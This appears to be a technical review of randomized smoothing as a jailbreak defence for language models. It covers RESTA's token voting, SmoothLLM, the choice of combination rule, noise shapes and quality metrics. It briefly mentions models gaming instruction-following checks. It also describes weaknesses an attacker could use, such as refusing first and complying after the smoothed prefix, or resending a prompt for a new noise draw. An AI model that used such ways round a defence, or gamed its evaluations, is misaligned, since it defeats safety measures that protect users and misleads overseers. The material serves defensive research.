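# Randomized smoothing of language model outputs and its cost to output quality

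## What does it mean to smooth a language model's output?

Randomized smoothing is a technique for making a machine-learning model's output less sensitive to small changes in its input. An operator runs the model on several copies of the input, each with its own random noise, and combines the results. Researchers proposed the technique in 2018 and 2019 to defend image classifiers against images altered to mislead them. Since 2023, several groups have adapted it to large language models, mainly to stop specially written prompts from drawing out harmful answers. However, adding noise to the prompt may make the model produce worse text.

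### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) split the model into two parts. The first is a lookup table that turns each token of the prompt into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token. The second is the rest of the network, which takes the sequence of embeddings and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, embeds it and runs the network again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

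The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If token i has the logit zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2.0, 1.9 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 49%, 44% and 7%, which form the next-token distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here the first. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick the second token about 44% of the time.

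Greedy choice involves no randomness, but it can still be fragile. Raising the second logit in the example by 0.2 puts the second token ahead, 49% to 45%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when the top probabilities are close, even tiny numerical variations in the logits can change which token is chosen.

Small numerical differences can lead a language model to give many different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which a large Qwen model was asked 1,000 times, under greedy decoding, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". By the end of 1,000 tokens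 there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. The differences came from rounding, which varies with the number of requests a server handles at once.

Most such forks are harmless rewordings, but some change the substance. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a story that begins with Billy waking up in either a hotel or a spaceship, a difference of one word. Similarly, a model working out who the British head of state is names Queen Elizabeth if it writes that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024. The team tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks by replacing each token of an answer in turn with its likely alternatives and regenerating the rest many times. In one trivia question, the correct actress was the most likely answer until the 34th token, where the probability became concentrated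 on a wrong answer.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 also produce diverging outputs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites measurements in which reasoning models used greedy decoding on different hardware set-ups, and their outputs diverged within about the first 100 tokens on essentially every problem.

### Adversarial inputs and jailbreaks

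Rounding errors are not deliberate, but an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) describe an adversarial example as a small alteration to a correctly classified input that makes the classifier return a wrong label. In their example, a small sticker on a stop sign leads a self-driving car's vision system to report a yield sign. Researchers usually measure the size of the alteration with a norm, most commonly the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs.

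The corresponding problem for chat models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Some attacks use an automated search to find extra characters that look like gibberish to a person. Others rephrase the request in fluent language, sometimes using a second language model. Hase and colleagues point out how much depends on an answer's opening words. An answer that begins by agreeing to a request usually goes on to fulfil it, while one that begins with an apology usually goes on to explain the refusal. Attackers therefore have good reason to target the first few tokens of the answer.

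### Smoothing an image classifier

Three papers published in 2019 established randomized smoothing, two of which had circulated since 2018. Lecuyer and colleagues inserted a layer of random noise into an image classifier, ran it repeatedly, averaged the scores for each class and returned the class with the highest average. They took the reasoning from differential privacy, a theory of how to add noise to a database query so that no single record has much influence on the result, and applied it to pixels instead of records.

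Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, used a plainer recipe: add Gaussian noise to every pixel, classify the image, repeat, and return the class that comes up most often. They also proved that the result withstands larger attacks than the earlier analysis had shown. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its present name and the sharpest guarantee possible for Gaussian noise. Their definition is the standard one. For a base classifier f and an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns

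g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here ε is noise drawn independently for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so one estimates them by running the network on a finite number of noisy copies of the input and counting the outputs.

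A toy case with a single number as input shows why smoothing should help. The base classifier returns "cat" everywhere except between 0.10 and 0.15, where it returns "dog" by mistake, and above 2, where "dog" is right. The true input is 0, so an attacker can change the answer to "dog" by moving the input to 0.12. If the classifier is smoothed with σ = 1, about 96% of the noisy copies around the original input come out as "cat", and so do about 95% of those around the shifted input. The majority answer stays the same because the two sets of noisy copies overlap almost entirely, and only about 2% of either set falls between 0.10 and 0.15. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the same intuition in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*: the smoothed answer depends on a whole distribution of points around the input, and a small shift cannot change a distribution much. One can calculate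 how far the input can move before the majority might change, and this calculation yields a certificate.

The argument holds only if the shift is small compared with the noise and the majority is clear before the shift, since even a tiny shift can reverse a vote of 51 to 49. The argument also does not guarantee that the majority is right, because heavy noise destroys details that a classifier needs. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers correctly labelled 67% of unattacked images at a noise level of 0.25, 57% at 0.50 and 44% at 1.00.

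These classifiers were also trained to handle noise, which language models usually are not. Lecuyer and colleagues trained their network with the noise layer in place, and Li and colleagues trained theirs to give similar results on clean and noisy images. Hase and colleagues, by contrast, added noise to two chat models that were already trained, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B.

### From labels to text

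Applying this recipe to a language model raises two problems. The first is that text is discrete. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but adding 0.1 to "hotel" doesn't produce another word. Any change to the text itself replaces, inserts or deletes whole symbols, and a single replacement can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

The other obstacle is that a language model returns a sequence, whereas an image classifier returns one label from a fixed list. Seferis and colleagues reject the naive solution of treating every different answer as a separate class as essentially useless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible answers of just 20 tokens. Ten noisy copies would often give ten differently worded answers with one vote each, even if all ten meant the same thing.

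Researchers have tried to get around the first obstacle by adding noise in different places. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) change the prompt's characters by inserting random ones, swapping some for others or overwriting a short stretch. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) varies the wording instead, using copies that rephrase the prompt but keep its meaning. Hase and colleagues add noise to the embeddings rather than the text. Embeddings are vectors of real numbers, so Gaussian noise applies to them as directly as it does to pixels. The noisy vector generally doesn't correspond to any token, but the network can still process it. However, an attacker still edits tokens, and swapping one token can move an embedding a long way, so a small edit to the text is not necessarily a small shift in the sense of the toy example.

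The sequence problem has two kinds of solution. One is to let the model finish an answer for each noisy copy of the input and then sort the answers into a few groups. Robey and colleagues have a judge mark each answer as a jailbreak or not, then return a random answer that agrees with the majority verdict. Seferis and colleagues, who add noise to images that accompany a prompt, also propose grouping answers by meaning, with a second language model deciding which are equivalent. Either way, the user receives an answer the base model wrote from a single noisy input.

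The alternative is to combine the copies at every token, as Hase and colleagues do by majority vote. Choosing the next token is already a classification problem, with the vocabulary as the list of classes, so the original method works without a judge. The resulting text can differ from what any one copy would have produced alone.

### Measures of robustness and quality

Any test of smoothing must measure both resistance to attack and the quality of ordinary answers, because a model that returned only noise would resist every jailbreak.

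The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of hostile prompts that draw a harmful answer. Robey and colleagues define it as the average of a function that equals 1 if a response is objectionable and 0 if not. A person, a search for a telltale phrase or another language model can judge the responses, and the rate depends heavily on which is used. Hase and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct label each response "safe" or "unsafe" without seeing the prompt. Such a judge would presumably label gibberish safe, so a low rate may reflect broken answers as well as refusals.

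Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) attributes misleading comparisons to test prompts that are not really harmful and to judges that don't follow the intended standard. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also attributes them to procedural choices, such as how many attempts an attacker gets and how the evaluator pools the results.

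Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and researchers often use it as a stand-in for fluency. It is the exponential of the negative average log-probability that the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable, but not always better. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that rewarding a model directly for a high average log-probability, and therefore low perplexity, encouraged it to repeat phrases.

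Benchmark accuracy is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly in a set with known answers. Two common sets are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school-level arithmetic word problems.

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so AlpacaEval compares responses instead. The model under test and a reference model both respond to 805 instructions, and a strong language model estimates how likely the tested model's response is to be the better one in each pair (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The win rate is the average of these estimates, and a model compared with itself scores 50%.

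The original version favoured long answers. GPT-4 scored 22.9% when its prompt asked for brevity and 64.3% when it asked for detail. Dubois and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model of the judge's preferences and used it to compute what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length, which narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Deliberate cheating is still possible. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% from submitting the same text whatever the instruction.

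Win rates mean little unless we know the reference model. Hase and colleagues used stored answers from Vicuna-13B as the reference and GPT-4o as the judge. Vicuna-13B without any defence had a win rate of 61.5%, which is the baseline for measuring any loss due to smoothing.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which uses 541 prompts to test whether a model follows 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. The strict score checks the response as it stands. The loose score also accepts a response that passes once the program has removed formatting marks, the first line or the last line. Either score can count single instructions or whole prompts, and a prompt passes only if the response follows all its instructions. The same GPT-4 responses scored 76.9%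 by the strictest of these four counts and 85.4% by the most lenient. Hase and colleagues report the loose score per prompt, on which undefended Vicuna-13B scored 47%.

A checking program does not measure whether a response is useful. Yoon and colleagues tested a recent DeepSeek model on IFBench, a harder successor to IFEval. Asked for an explanation that contained exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the five numbers and received full credit. The two instruction-following measures, IFEval and AlpacaEval, can also move in opposite directions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model specifically to satisfy checkable constraints raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% but lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 21.3%.

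## How are the noisy copies combined into one next token?

Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation (RESTA), a method from Hase and colleagues, chooses each new token by majority vote among the noisy copies. An operator could instead average the copies' probabilities or their logits. The three rules can pick different tokens from the same copies.

### The RESTA algorithm

A chat model's prompt contains more than the user's message. The software places the message inside a fixed template, usually after a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. RESTA takes the whole sequence and writes an answer as follows:

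1. Look up the embedding of every token in the sequence.
2. Make k copies of these embeddings and add random noise to the user's part of each copy, with separate noise for every token and every copy.
3. Run the rest of the network on each copy and note the token with the highest logit.
4. Choose the token that the most copies rank first.
5. Embed this token and append it, without noise, to every noisy copy and to the original clean sequence.
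6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the answer has l tokens. After that, run only the clean sequence and choose its top token each time, until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches its maximum length.

Hase and colleagues used 10 copies and smoothed the first 20 tokens. They added no noise to the system prompt or template because an attacker cannot edit them. They also tried four shapes of noise. The simplest adds an independent Gaussian number to each coordinate of an embedding.

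In RESTA, step 5 makes every copy continue the same text. If each copy wrote its own answer, the answers would soon diverge, and a vote on the tenth token would compare words from ten different sentences. Sharing the text probably also makes early majorities grow. Suppose six copies predict "Sorry" as the first word and four predict "Sure". All ten then continue from "Sorry", so the four that predicted "Sure" are now likely to produce a refusal too.

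The token with the most votes wins, even without a majority, so four votes out of ten can be enough. The published algorithm has no rule for ties, which are possible with ten copies. The outcome of a tie therefore depends on the software, which might, for instance, pick whichever tied token comes first in the vocabulary list.

RESTA draws the noise once per prompt, so if the noise hides an important word in one copy, that copy lacks the word in all 20 votes. An attack that survives the noise in a copy likewise stays there for every vote. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of surviving in each copy, the copies where it survives all vote for compliance, and the rest all vote for refusal. In about 4.7% of draws, the attack would survive in six or more of the ten copies and win every vote. Another 10% of draws would produce a five-to-five tie.

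With fresh noise for every token, the attack would still have a 4.7% chance of an outright win at each position, but it would rarely win several positions in a row. However, the software would have to process the user's message again for every token, whereas with fixed noise it can store and reuse most of that work. With fixed noise, an attacker can also get a new draw by sending the prompt again. At a 4.7% chance per attempt, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 62% of the time. An operator could prevent this by always using the same noise for the same prompt, although a slightly reworded prompt would still get a new draw.

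### Prefix smoothing

Smoothing only the first few tokens saves computation, because the model runs on k copies for l tokens and on a single sequence for the rest. Hase and colleagues justify this by arguing that an answer that begins by complying or refusing tends to continue that way. They point out that Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack that searches for a hostile string to add to a request, relies on the same tendency. GCG optimizes the string only to make the answer open by accepting the request, and the model generates the rest.

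From token 21 onwards, the model goes back to using the original prompt, including any hostile text. Answers in the jailbreak tests could be up to 150 tokens long, so the base model could generate up to 130 of them from the unaltered hostile prompt. Only the first 20 tokens protect this part of the answer. In principle, a prompt could get around the defence by making the model refuse in its first sentence and comply in its second.

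For ordinary requests, returning to the clean prompt helps because the model can again see names and numbers that the noise had obscured, and can use the correct details in the rest of the answer. But it has to continue from the opening that the vote produced, even if that opening is wrong.

The benefit also depends on the length of the answer. In an essay of 1,000 tokens, prefix smoothing directly affects 2% of the text. A multiple-choice answer or a one-line reply fits within the first 20 tokens, so the base model generates none of it from the clean prompt. Setting l to zero turns smoothing off, and setting it to the maximum length or more smooths the whole answer.

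### Three ways to combine the copies

Hase and colleagues considered only greedy decoding, for simplicity. RESTA chooses the next token by a vote over each copy's top token, rather than by averaging the copies' next-token distributions. The vote ignores how probable each top token is, so a copy that gives "Sorry" 51% and "Sure" 49% counts as much as one that gives them 99% and 1%.

A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), describes both voting and averaging next-token distributions as simple ways to combine several models' predictions. The same methods work for several noisy copies run through one model. Let pᵢ(v) be the probability that copy i gives to token v, and zᵢ(v) the corresponding logit. Probability averaging uses the ordinary mean:

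p̄(v) = [p₁(v) + … + pₖ(v)] / k.

Logit averaging takes the mean of the logits, [z₁(v) + … + zₖ(v)] / k, and then applies softmax. Within one copy, a token's logit equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Averaging the logits therefore averages the logarithms of the probabilities, and softmax removes the constants. The result is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

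q(v) = [p₁(v) × … × pₖ(v)]^(1/k) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over the whole vocabulary.

These rules can disagree even with only three copies and three possible tokens. Suppose copies 1 and 2 give identical probabilities, and copy 3 gives very different ones.

| Token | Copies 1 and 2 (each) | Copy 3 | Votes | Probability averaging | Logit averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.02 | **2** | 0.34 | 0.24 |
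| B | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1 | **0.36** | 0.36 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | **0.40** |

The vote picks A, because two copies rank it first. Probability averaging picks B, because copy 3 gives it such a high probability. Logit averaging picks C, which no copy ranks first. The geometric means before rescaling are 0.17 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.29 for C. A's probability of 0.02 in copy 3 lowers A's mean, and B's probability of 0.15 in the other two copies lowers B's, while C has a probability of at least 0.20 in every copy.

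In *StableTTA*, Li, Cheng and Gu (2026) give a similar example for image classifiers, in which three sets of logits produce three different winners. They observe that such disagreements are more likely when the logits vary widely between copies. The choice of rule therefore probably matters more as the noise level rises.

### How much one copy can change the result

The best answer in the example depends on why copy 3 differs. Only in that copy, the noise may have destroyed either an attack or the question itself.

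The rules differ in how much a single outlying copy can affect the result. In voting, the copy counts as one vote, however extreme its probabilities are. In probability averaging with ten copies, it can change a token's probability by at most 0.1. Logit averaging has no such limit, because the logarithm of a probability can be arbitrarily negative. If one of the ten copies gives a token a probability of one in ten billion, that copy multiplies the token's geometric mean by 0.1, and a smaller probability would reduce the mean further.

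This sensitivity could help against attacks. If the noise has broken an attack in most copies, the very low probabilities of "Sure" in those copies will outweigh its high probability in a single remaining copy. But one copy that the noise has badly damaged can also lower the combined score of a correct token that has a high probability in the other nine.

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive both kinds of averaging from the principle of choosing the distribution m that differs least from the members' distributions. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)], which is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It grows very large when q gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under p.

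The divergence is not symmetric, so its direction matters. Probability averaging minimises the mean of KL(pᵢ‖m), so the combined distribution m must leave some probability for every token that is likely under any copy. Logit averaging minimises the mean of KL(m‖pᵢ), which penalises probability on tokens that are very unlikely under even one copy. It therefore favours tokens that are reasonably likely under all copies.

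*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives stability results for voting and probability averaging. A vote cannot change if more than half of the members keep the same answer when the input changes. With probability averaging, the combined distribution diverges by no more than the members' distributions do on average. The averaging result assumes that every comparison uses the same preceding text, which is no longer true once two answers differ.

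### What happens when the model samples

Greedy decoding always picks the top token of the combined distribution, so the other probabilities matter only when sampling. Averaging the copies' probabilities tends to make sampling more random.

Entropy measures this randomness. In bits, it is H(p) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v). It is zero if one token is certain, and 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely. The averaged distribution always has at least the mean entropy of the copies:

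H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(pₖ)] / k = [KL(p₁‖p̄) + … + KL(pₖ‖p̄)] / k ≥ 0,

with the logarithms in KL also taken to base 2. To see why, write each divergence on the right as Σ pᵢ(v) log₂ pᵢ(v) − Σ pᵢ(v) log₂ p̄(v) and average over the copies. The first sum becomes minus the mean entropy, and the second becomes the entropy of the averaged distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, so the difference cannot be negative either, and it is zero only if all copies agree exactly. It is also never more than log₂ k, or about 3.3 bits for ten copies.

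In the example with tokens A, B and C, copies 1 and 2 each have an entropy of 1.44 bits and copy 3 has 0.86, for a mean of 1.25. The averaged distribution has 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three tokens, so sampling from it is close to picking one of the three uniformly at random, even though each copy gives one token a clearly higher probability than the others.

Logit averaging can raise or lower entropy. Suppose one copy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495, and another gives 0.01, 0.495 and 0.495. Each has an entropy of 1.07 bits. Probability averaging leaves C at 0.495 and raises the entropy to 1.50 bits. Logit averaging raises C to 0.78 and lowers the entropy to 0.98 bits, because only C has a high probability in both copies.

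Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* that drawing a token from the averaged distribution is equivalent to picking one member at random and drawing a token from that member alone. Either way, the probability of token v is the mean of the members' probabilities for v. The researchers confirmed this with ensembles of different language models. On GSM8K, one pair scored 83.1% with full averaging and 83.0% when each token came from one randomly picked member.

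Sampling from the averaged probabilities is equivalent to picking one copy at random and sampling from it, so averaging reduces a bad copy's influence without removing it. If one copy in ten is certain to open with "Sure" and the others never do, the user gets that opening 10% of the time, whereas a majority vote would never produce it. Fu and colleagues note that the equivalence fails for greedy decoding, because the most probable token of the average depends on all the copies at once.

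Sampling whole answers from the average of the copies' distributions does not recover the accuracy lost to noise either. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected accuracy of an ensemble that samples this way is the weighted mean of its members' accuracies. A smoothed model that did this would therefore be exactly as accurate as its average noisy copy. If the model instead averages the distributions at each token, with every copy continuing from the same text, the equality is guaranteed only for one-token answers, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test. For longer answers, accuracy could be higher or lower.

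De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, used a second language model to reword a question in several ways, then combined the next-token distributions for all the versions. They observed, without reporting figures, that plain averaging tended to give worse answers because it sometimes sampled tokens that were likely under only some of the wordings. They therefore used the rescaled geometric mean, which is the same as logit averaging.

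Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025), in *When to Ensemble*, also found that averaged distributions could become too flat, and added a step to sharpen them when no token had a probability above one half. Two different models that scored 72.4% and 74.8% alone on a set of mathematics problems scored only 59.6% when combined at every token. But the researchers attribute much of the harm to models splitting words into tokens differently, which cannot happen between noisy copies run through the same model.

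### Which rule works best?

No published study appears to compare all three rules in text generation, with or without embedding noise. Existing comparisons cover two rules at a time or deal with classification.

The closest comparison is by Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*. They altered the image and text of each question, for instance by blurring the image or adding simulated typing errors, and gave eight versions to a small model that answers questions about images. As in RESTA, the versions shared one answer, and the model chose each token greedily after combining their predictions. Across nine benchmarks, the mean score was 43.8 without the altered versions, 46.6 with majority voting and 47.9 with probability averaging. Averaging scored higher than voting on every benchmark except image captioning, where voting scored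 18.4 and averaging 15.9.

Kaya and colleagues suggest that averaging does better than voting because it keeps information about confidence that voting discards. This is plausible for harmless alterations, but their tests included no attacker. An attacker would try to make some copies strongly favour the wrong token. Voting limits each copy's influence, and that could then matter more than the lost information.

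The best evidence comparing probability averaging with logit averaging comes from Chan and colleagues. They tested three language models on five tasks, including arithmetic, database queries and multiple-choice questions, with two different prompts per task. The product rule, which corresponds to logit averaging, scored higher than probability averaging in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and tied in the other. Many of the differences were only one to three percentage points. The largest was for Phi-4 on arithmetic, where the product rule scored 33.1% and probability averaging scored 3.9%, while the two prompts alone scored 15.4% and 5.3%. The product rule beat the better of the two prompts in only 8 of the 15 combinations.

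These results do not transfer directly to RESTA, because Chan and colleagues tried to combine the probabilities of entire answers instead of single tokens. In a small experiment, they gave GPT-2, an early language model, the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for completions that suited both. Multiplying the probabilities at each token gave too much weight to bland completions such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Scores from a prompt that asked for a physicist and author had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-answer scores but only 0.09 with the token-by-token scores.

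A smoothed model that averages logits would do so token by token, so it might also favour bland phrases that fit every copy. The effect should be smaller, because noisy copies of a single prompt should differ less from each other than a question about physicists differs from one about authors.

Two older studies also favour averaging over voting. In text classification, *Robust Embeddings Via Distributions* (2021) sampled several embeddings for each misspelled or otherwise noisy word and found that a simple average of the logits worked best of the rules tried. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) combined different models' predictions for each byte of text, which outperformed voting on every benchmark except GSM8K.

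The evidence suggests that RESTA's vote may produce somewhat lower quality than averaging on ordinary prompts, but does not show which rule best resists attacks.

### SmoothLLM combines whole answers

SmoothLLM, the earlier defence by Robey and colleagues, uses a majority vote on complete answers instead of tokens. It changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy of the user's prompt, without needing to know whether or where the prompt contains an attack. The model answers each copy, a judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the user receives a random answer from the majority group.

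With the default threshold of one half, SmoothLLM counts a prompt as a successful attack only if more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, so it treats a tie as safe. If more than half are jailbreaks, it returns one of them instead of a refusal.

On a harmless request, this vote usually has no effect on quality, because all the answers are safe and the user receives one of them at random. That answer may come from a copy of the prompt that the model misread, even if the other nine copies produced better answers. In RESTA, by contrast, the other copies can outvote a misread one at each of the first 20 tokens, and the base model then continues from the clean prompt.

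Kaya and colleagues argue that combining at every token can also correct mistakes before they spread. If each token of a 100-token answer has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the whole answer has a 37% chance of being free of errors. At 99.5% per token, that chance rises to 61%. This calculation is stricter than real text requires, since many different tokens can be acceptable at the same position.

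Their measurements support combining at every token less strongly than the averages suggest. That method scored 47.9 on average, compared with 40.9 for a majority vote on finished answers. But its lead comes entirely from one multiple-choice benchmark, AI2D, where it scored 68.8 and the vote scored 3.6. On the other eight benchmarks, the vote was slightly ahead, averaging 45.5 against 45.2.

Where to add the noise and how to combine the copies are separate choices. Hase and colleagues also tested a hybrid that changes characters, as SmoothLLM does, but votes on each of the first 20 tokens, as RESTA does. This lets readers judge the effect of embedding noise separately from that of the token vote.

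### Who can use embedding noise?

Running RESTA requires feeding altered embeddings into the network, reading the top token for each copy and appending the most common one to every copy. A company can do this with its own model, as can anyone who runs a model with published weights, but a customer who can only send and receive text cannot, because the embeddings exist only on the provider's computers.

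Robey and colleagues designed SmoothLLM for both closed and open models. It needs only the ability to send several versions of a prompt and judge the answers, so a business that builds a chatbot on another company's model could add SmoothLLM itself, but it would have to ask the provider to add embedding noise.

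## What kind of noise disturbs an attack but keeps the meaning?

An operator who can alter a model's embeddings needs noise that is strong enough to break an attack but still lets the model understand the request. Hase and colleagues suspected that the direction of an embedding may carry much of a token's meaning, so they compared noise that changes this direction with noise meant to preserve it.

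### Four shapes of noise

Let e be the embedding of one token, with d coordinates and length ‖e‖. The vector u = e/‖e‖ points the same way but has length 1. Let z be a list of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let z₁ be the first of them. Hase and colleagues tried four shapes:

- Isotropic noise gives e + z, with no direction more likely than another.
- Hard directional noise gives e + z₁u, which moves the embedding forwards or backwards along its own line.
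- Soft directional noise gives e + z ⊙ u, where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Coordinate i therefore changes by zᵢuᵢ.
- Orthogonal noise gives e + (I − uuᵀ)z. The matrix removes the part of z that lies along e, so the shift is at right angles to the embedding.

Hard directional noise multiplies the whole embedding e by one random factor, 1 + z₁/‖e‖, while soft directional noise multiplies each coordinate by its own random factor, 1 + zᵢ/‖e‖. For example, a hard factor of 1.2 turns the embedding (3, 4) into (3.6, 4.8), which points in the same direction, while soft factors of 1.2 and 0.5 turn it into (3.6, 2), which points in a different direction.

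Despite its name, soft directional noise hardly moves the embedding e along e's own direction. The shift along e has a standard deviation of σ√(Σuᵢ⁴). If the coordinates of e are roughly Gaussian, Σuᵢ⁴ is about 3/d. With d = 5,120, the shift along e is about 2.4% as long as the whole shift, so nearly all of the shift is at right angles to e. Soft noise differs from isotropic noise mainly in that it is largest in the coordinates where the embedding is large.

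### Why the noise levels are not comparable

Hase and colleagues tested all four noise shapes on Vicuna-13B against GCG, the attack that searches for a hostile string. The attack success rate fell from near its undefended level to about zero as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.04 for isotropic and orthogonal noise, from 0.2 to 1.2 for hard noise, and from 0.5 to 2.5 for soft noise. The highest σ for soft noise is about 60 times the highest for isotropic noise, but this doesn't mean the embedding moves 60 times as far, because σ measures only the spread of the random numbers.

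The squared length of isotropic noise is the sum of d squares, each with mean σ², so its root-mean-square length is σ√d. Orthogonal noise loses one of the d dimensions, which reduces this to σ√(d − 1). Hard and soft noise both have a root-mean-square length of σ. For soft noise, this is because the mean squared length is σ²Σuᵢ² and the squares of the uᵢ sum to 1.

Vicuna-13B is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-13B, whose embeddings have 5,120 coordinates according to *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025). The square root of 5,120 is about 71.6, which gives these lengths:

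| Shape | Range of σ | Root-mean-square length | Typical turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.01–0.04 | 0.7–2.9 | 34°–69° |
| Orthogonal | 0.01–0.04 | 0.7–2.9 | 34°–69° |
| Soft | 0.5–2.5 | 0.5–2.5 | 25°–67° |
| Hard | 0.2–1.2 | 0.2–1.2 | 0° or 180° |

The angles in the last column assume an embedding length of 1.08. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured this average for text tokens in LLaVA-v1.5, a model that adds image input to Vicuna. They found averages between 0.80 and 1.38 in several newer models. Vicuna-13B's average may differ a little from LLaVA's, because training on images can change the embeddings. In one Qwen model, such training coincided with a rise in the average from 0.80 to 0.90.

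At the top of its range, isotropic noise is more than two and a half times as long as the embedding it disturbs. Soft noise reaches nearly the same length and rotates the embedding by nearly the same angle. Hard noise broke the attack at less than half that length.

The two kinds of noise also differ in how evenly they affect tokens, which the averages don't show. Isotropic noise has almost the same length for every token, because its squared length is the sum of thousands of independent squares. The length of hard noise depends on a single number for each token. At σ = 1, hard noise moves about 8% of tokens by less than 0.1 and about 5% by more than 2, so some tokens in each copy stay almost unchanged.

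All of these shifts are large compared with those in earlier work on noisy embeddings. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added noise while fine-tuning language models. The noise had a total length of about α/√3 over the whole sequence, where α is a setting they varied from 5 to 15. For α = 5 and a sequence of 100 tokens, the length is about 0.29 per token, a tenth of the length of isotropic noise at σ = 0.04.

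### How a token survives noise longer than itself

Noise this long can still leave a token identifiable because the embedding has so many dimensions. Suppose another token's embedding is a distance D from e. Isotropic noise brings the vector closer to the other token than to e only if it moves the vector more than D/2 toward that token, and its movement in any one direction has a standard deviation of σ. Two embeddings of length 1.08 at right angles are about 1.53 apart. At σ = 0.04, confusing them would take a movement of 19 standard deviations. If they were only 0.5 apart, it would still take more than six.

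A program that looked up the nearest token to each noisy vector would therefore recover the prompt almost perfectly. A language model instead rescales each vector to a standard size before using it, which shrinks the original embedding together with the noise. At σ = 0.04, the first attention layer receives the original embedding at about 35% of its usual strength, and the rest of its input is noise.

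Embedding noise carries through to later layers instead of simply being filtered out. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isotropic Embedding Perturbations for Robust Vision Language Encoders* that networks of this type have connections that carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, including any embedding noise. They studied noise in the training of image models, but language models have the same connections.

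A deliberate shift can be much shorter than a random one because an attacker can put all of it into the most damaging direction. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained models to resist targeted shifts of only 5–10% of the average embedding length. Isotropic noise at σ = 0.04 typically moves an embedding by 0.04 in any given direction, which is about 4% of 1.08. In the attacker's chosen direction, the long random shift may therefore be no larger than the short deliberate one.

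### What scaling does inside the model

Hard noise changes only an embedding's length, unless the random factor is negative. Hase and colleagues did not examine what this does inside the model, so the explanation here is an inference from the architecture.

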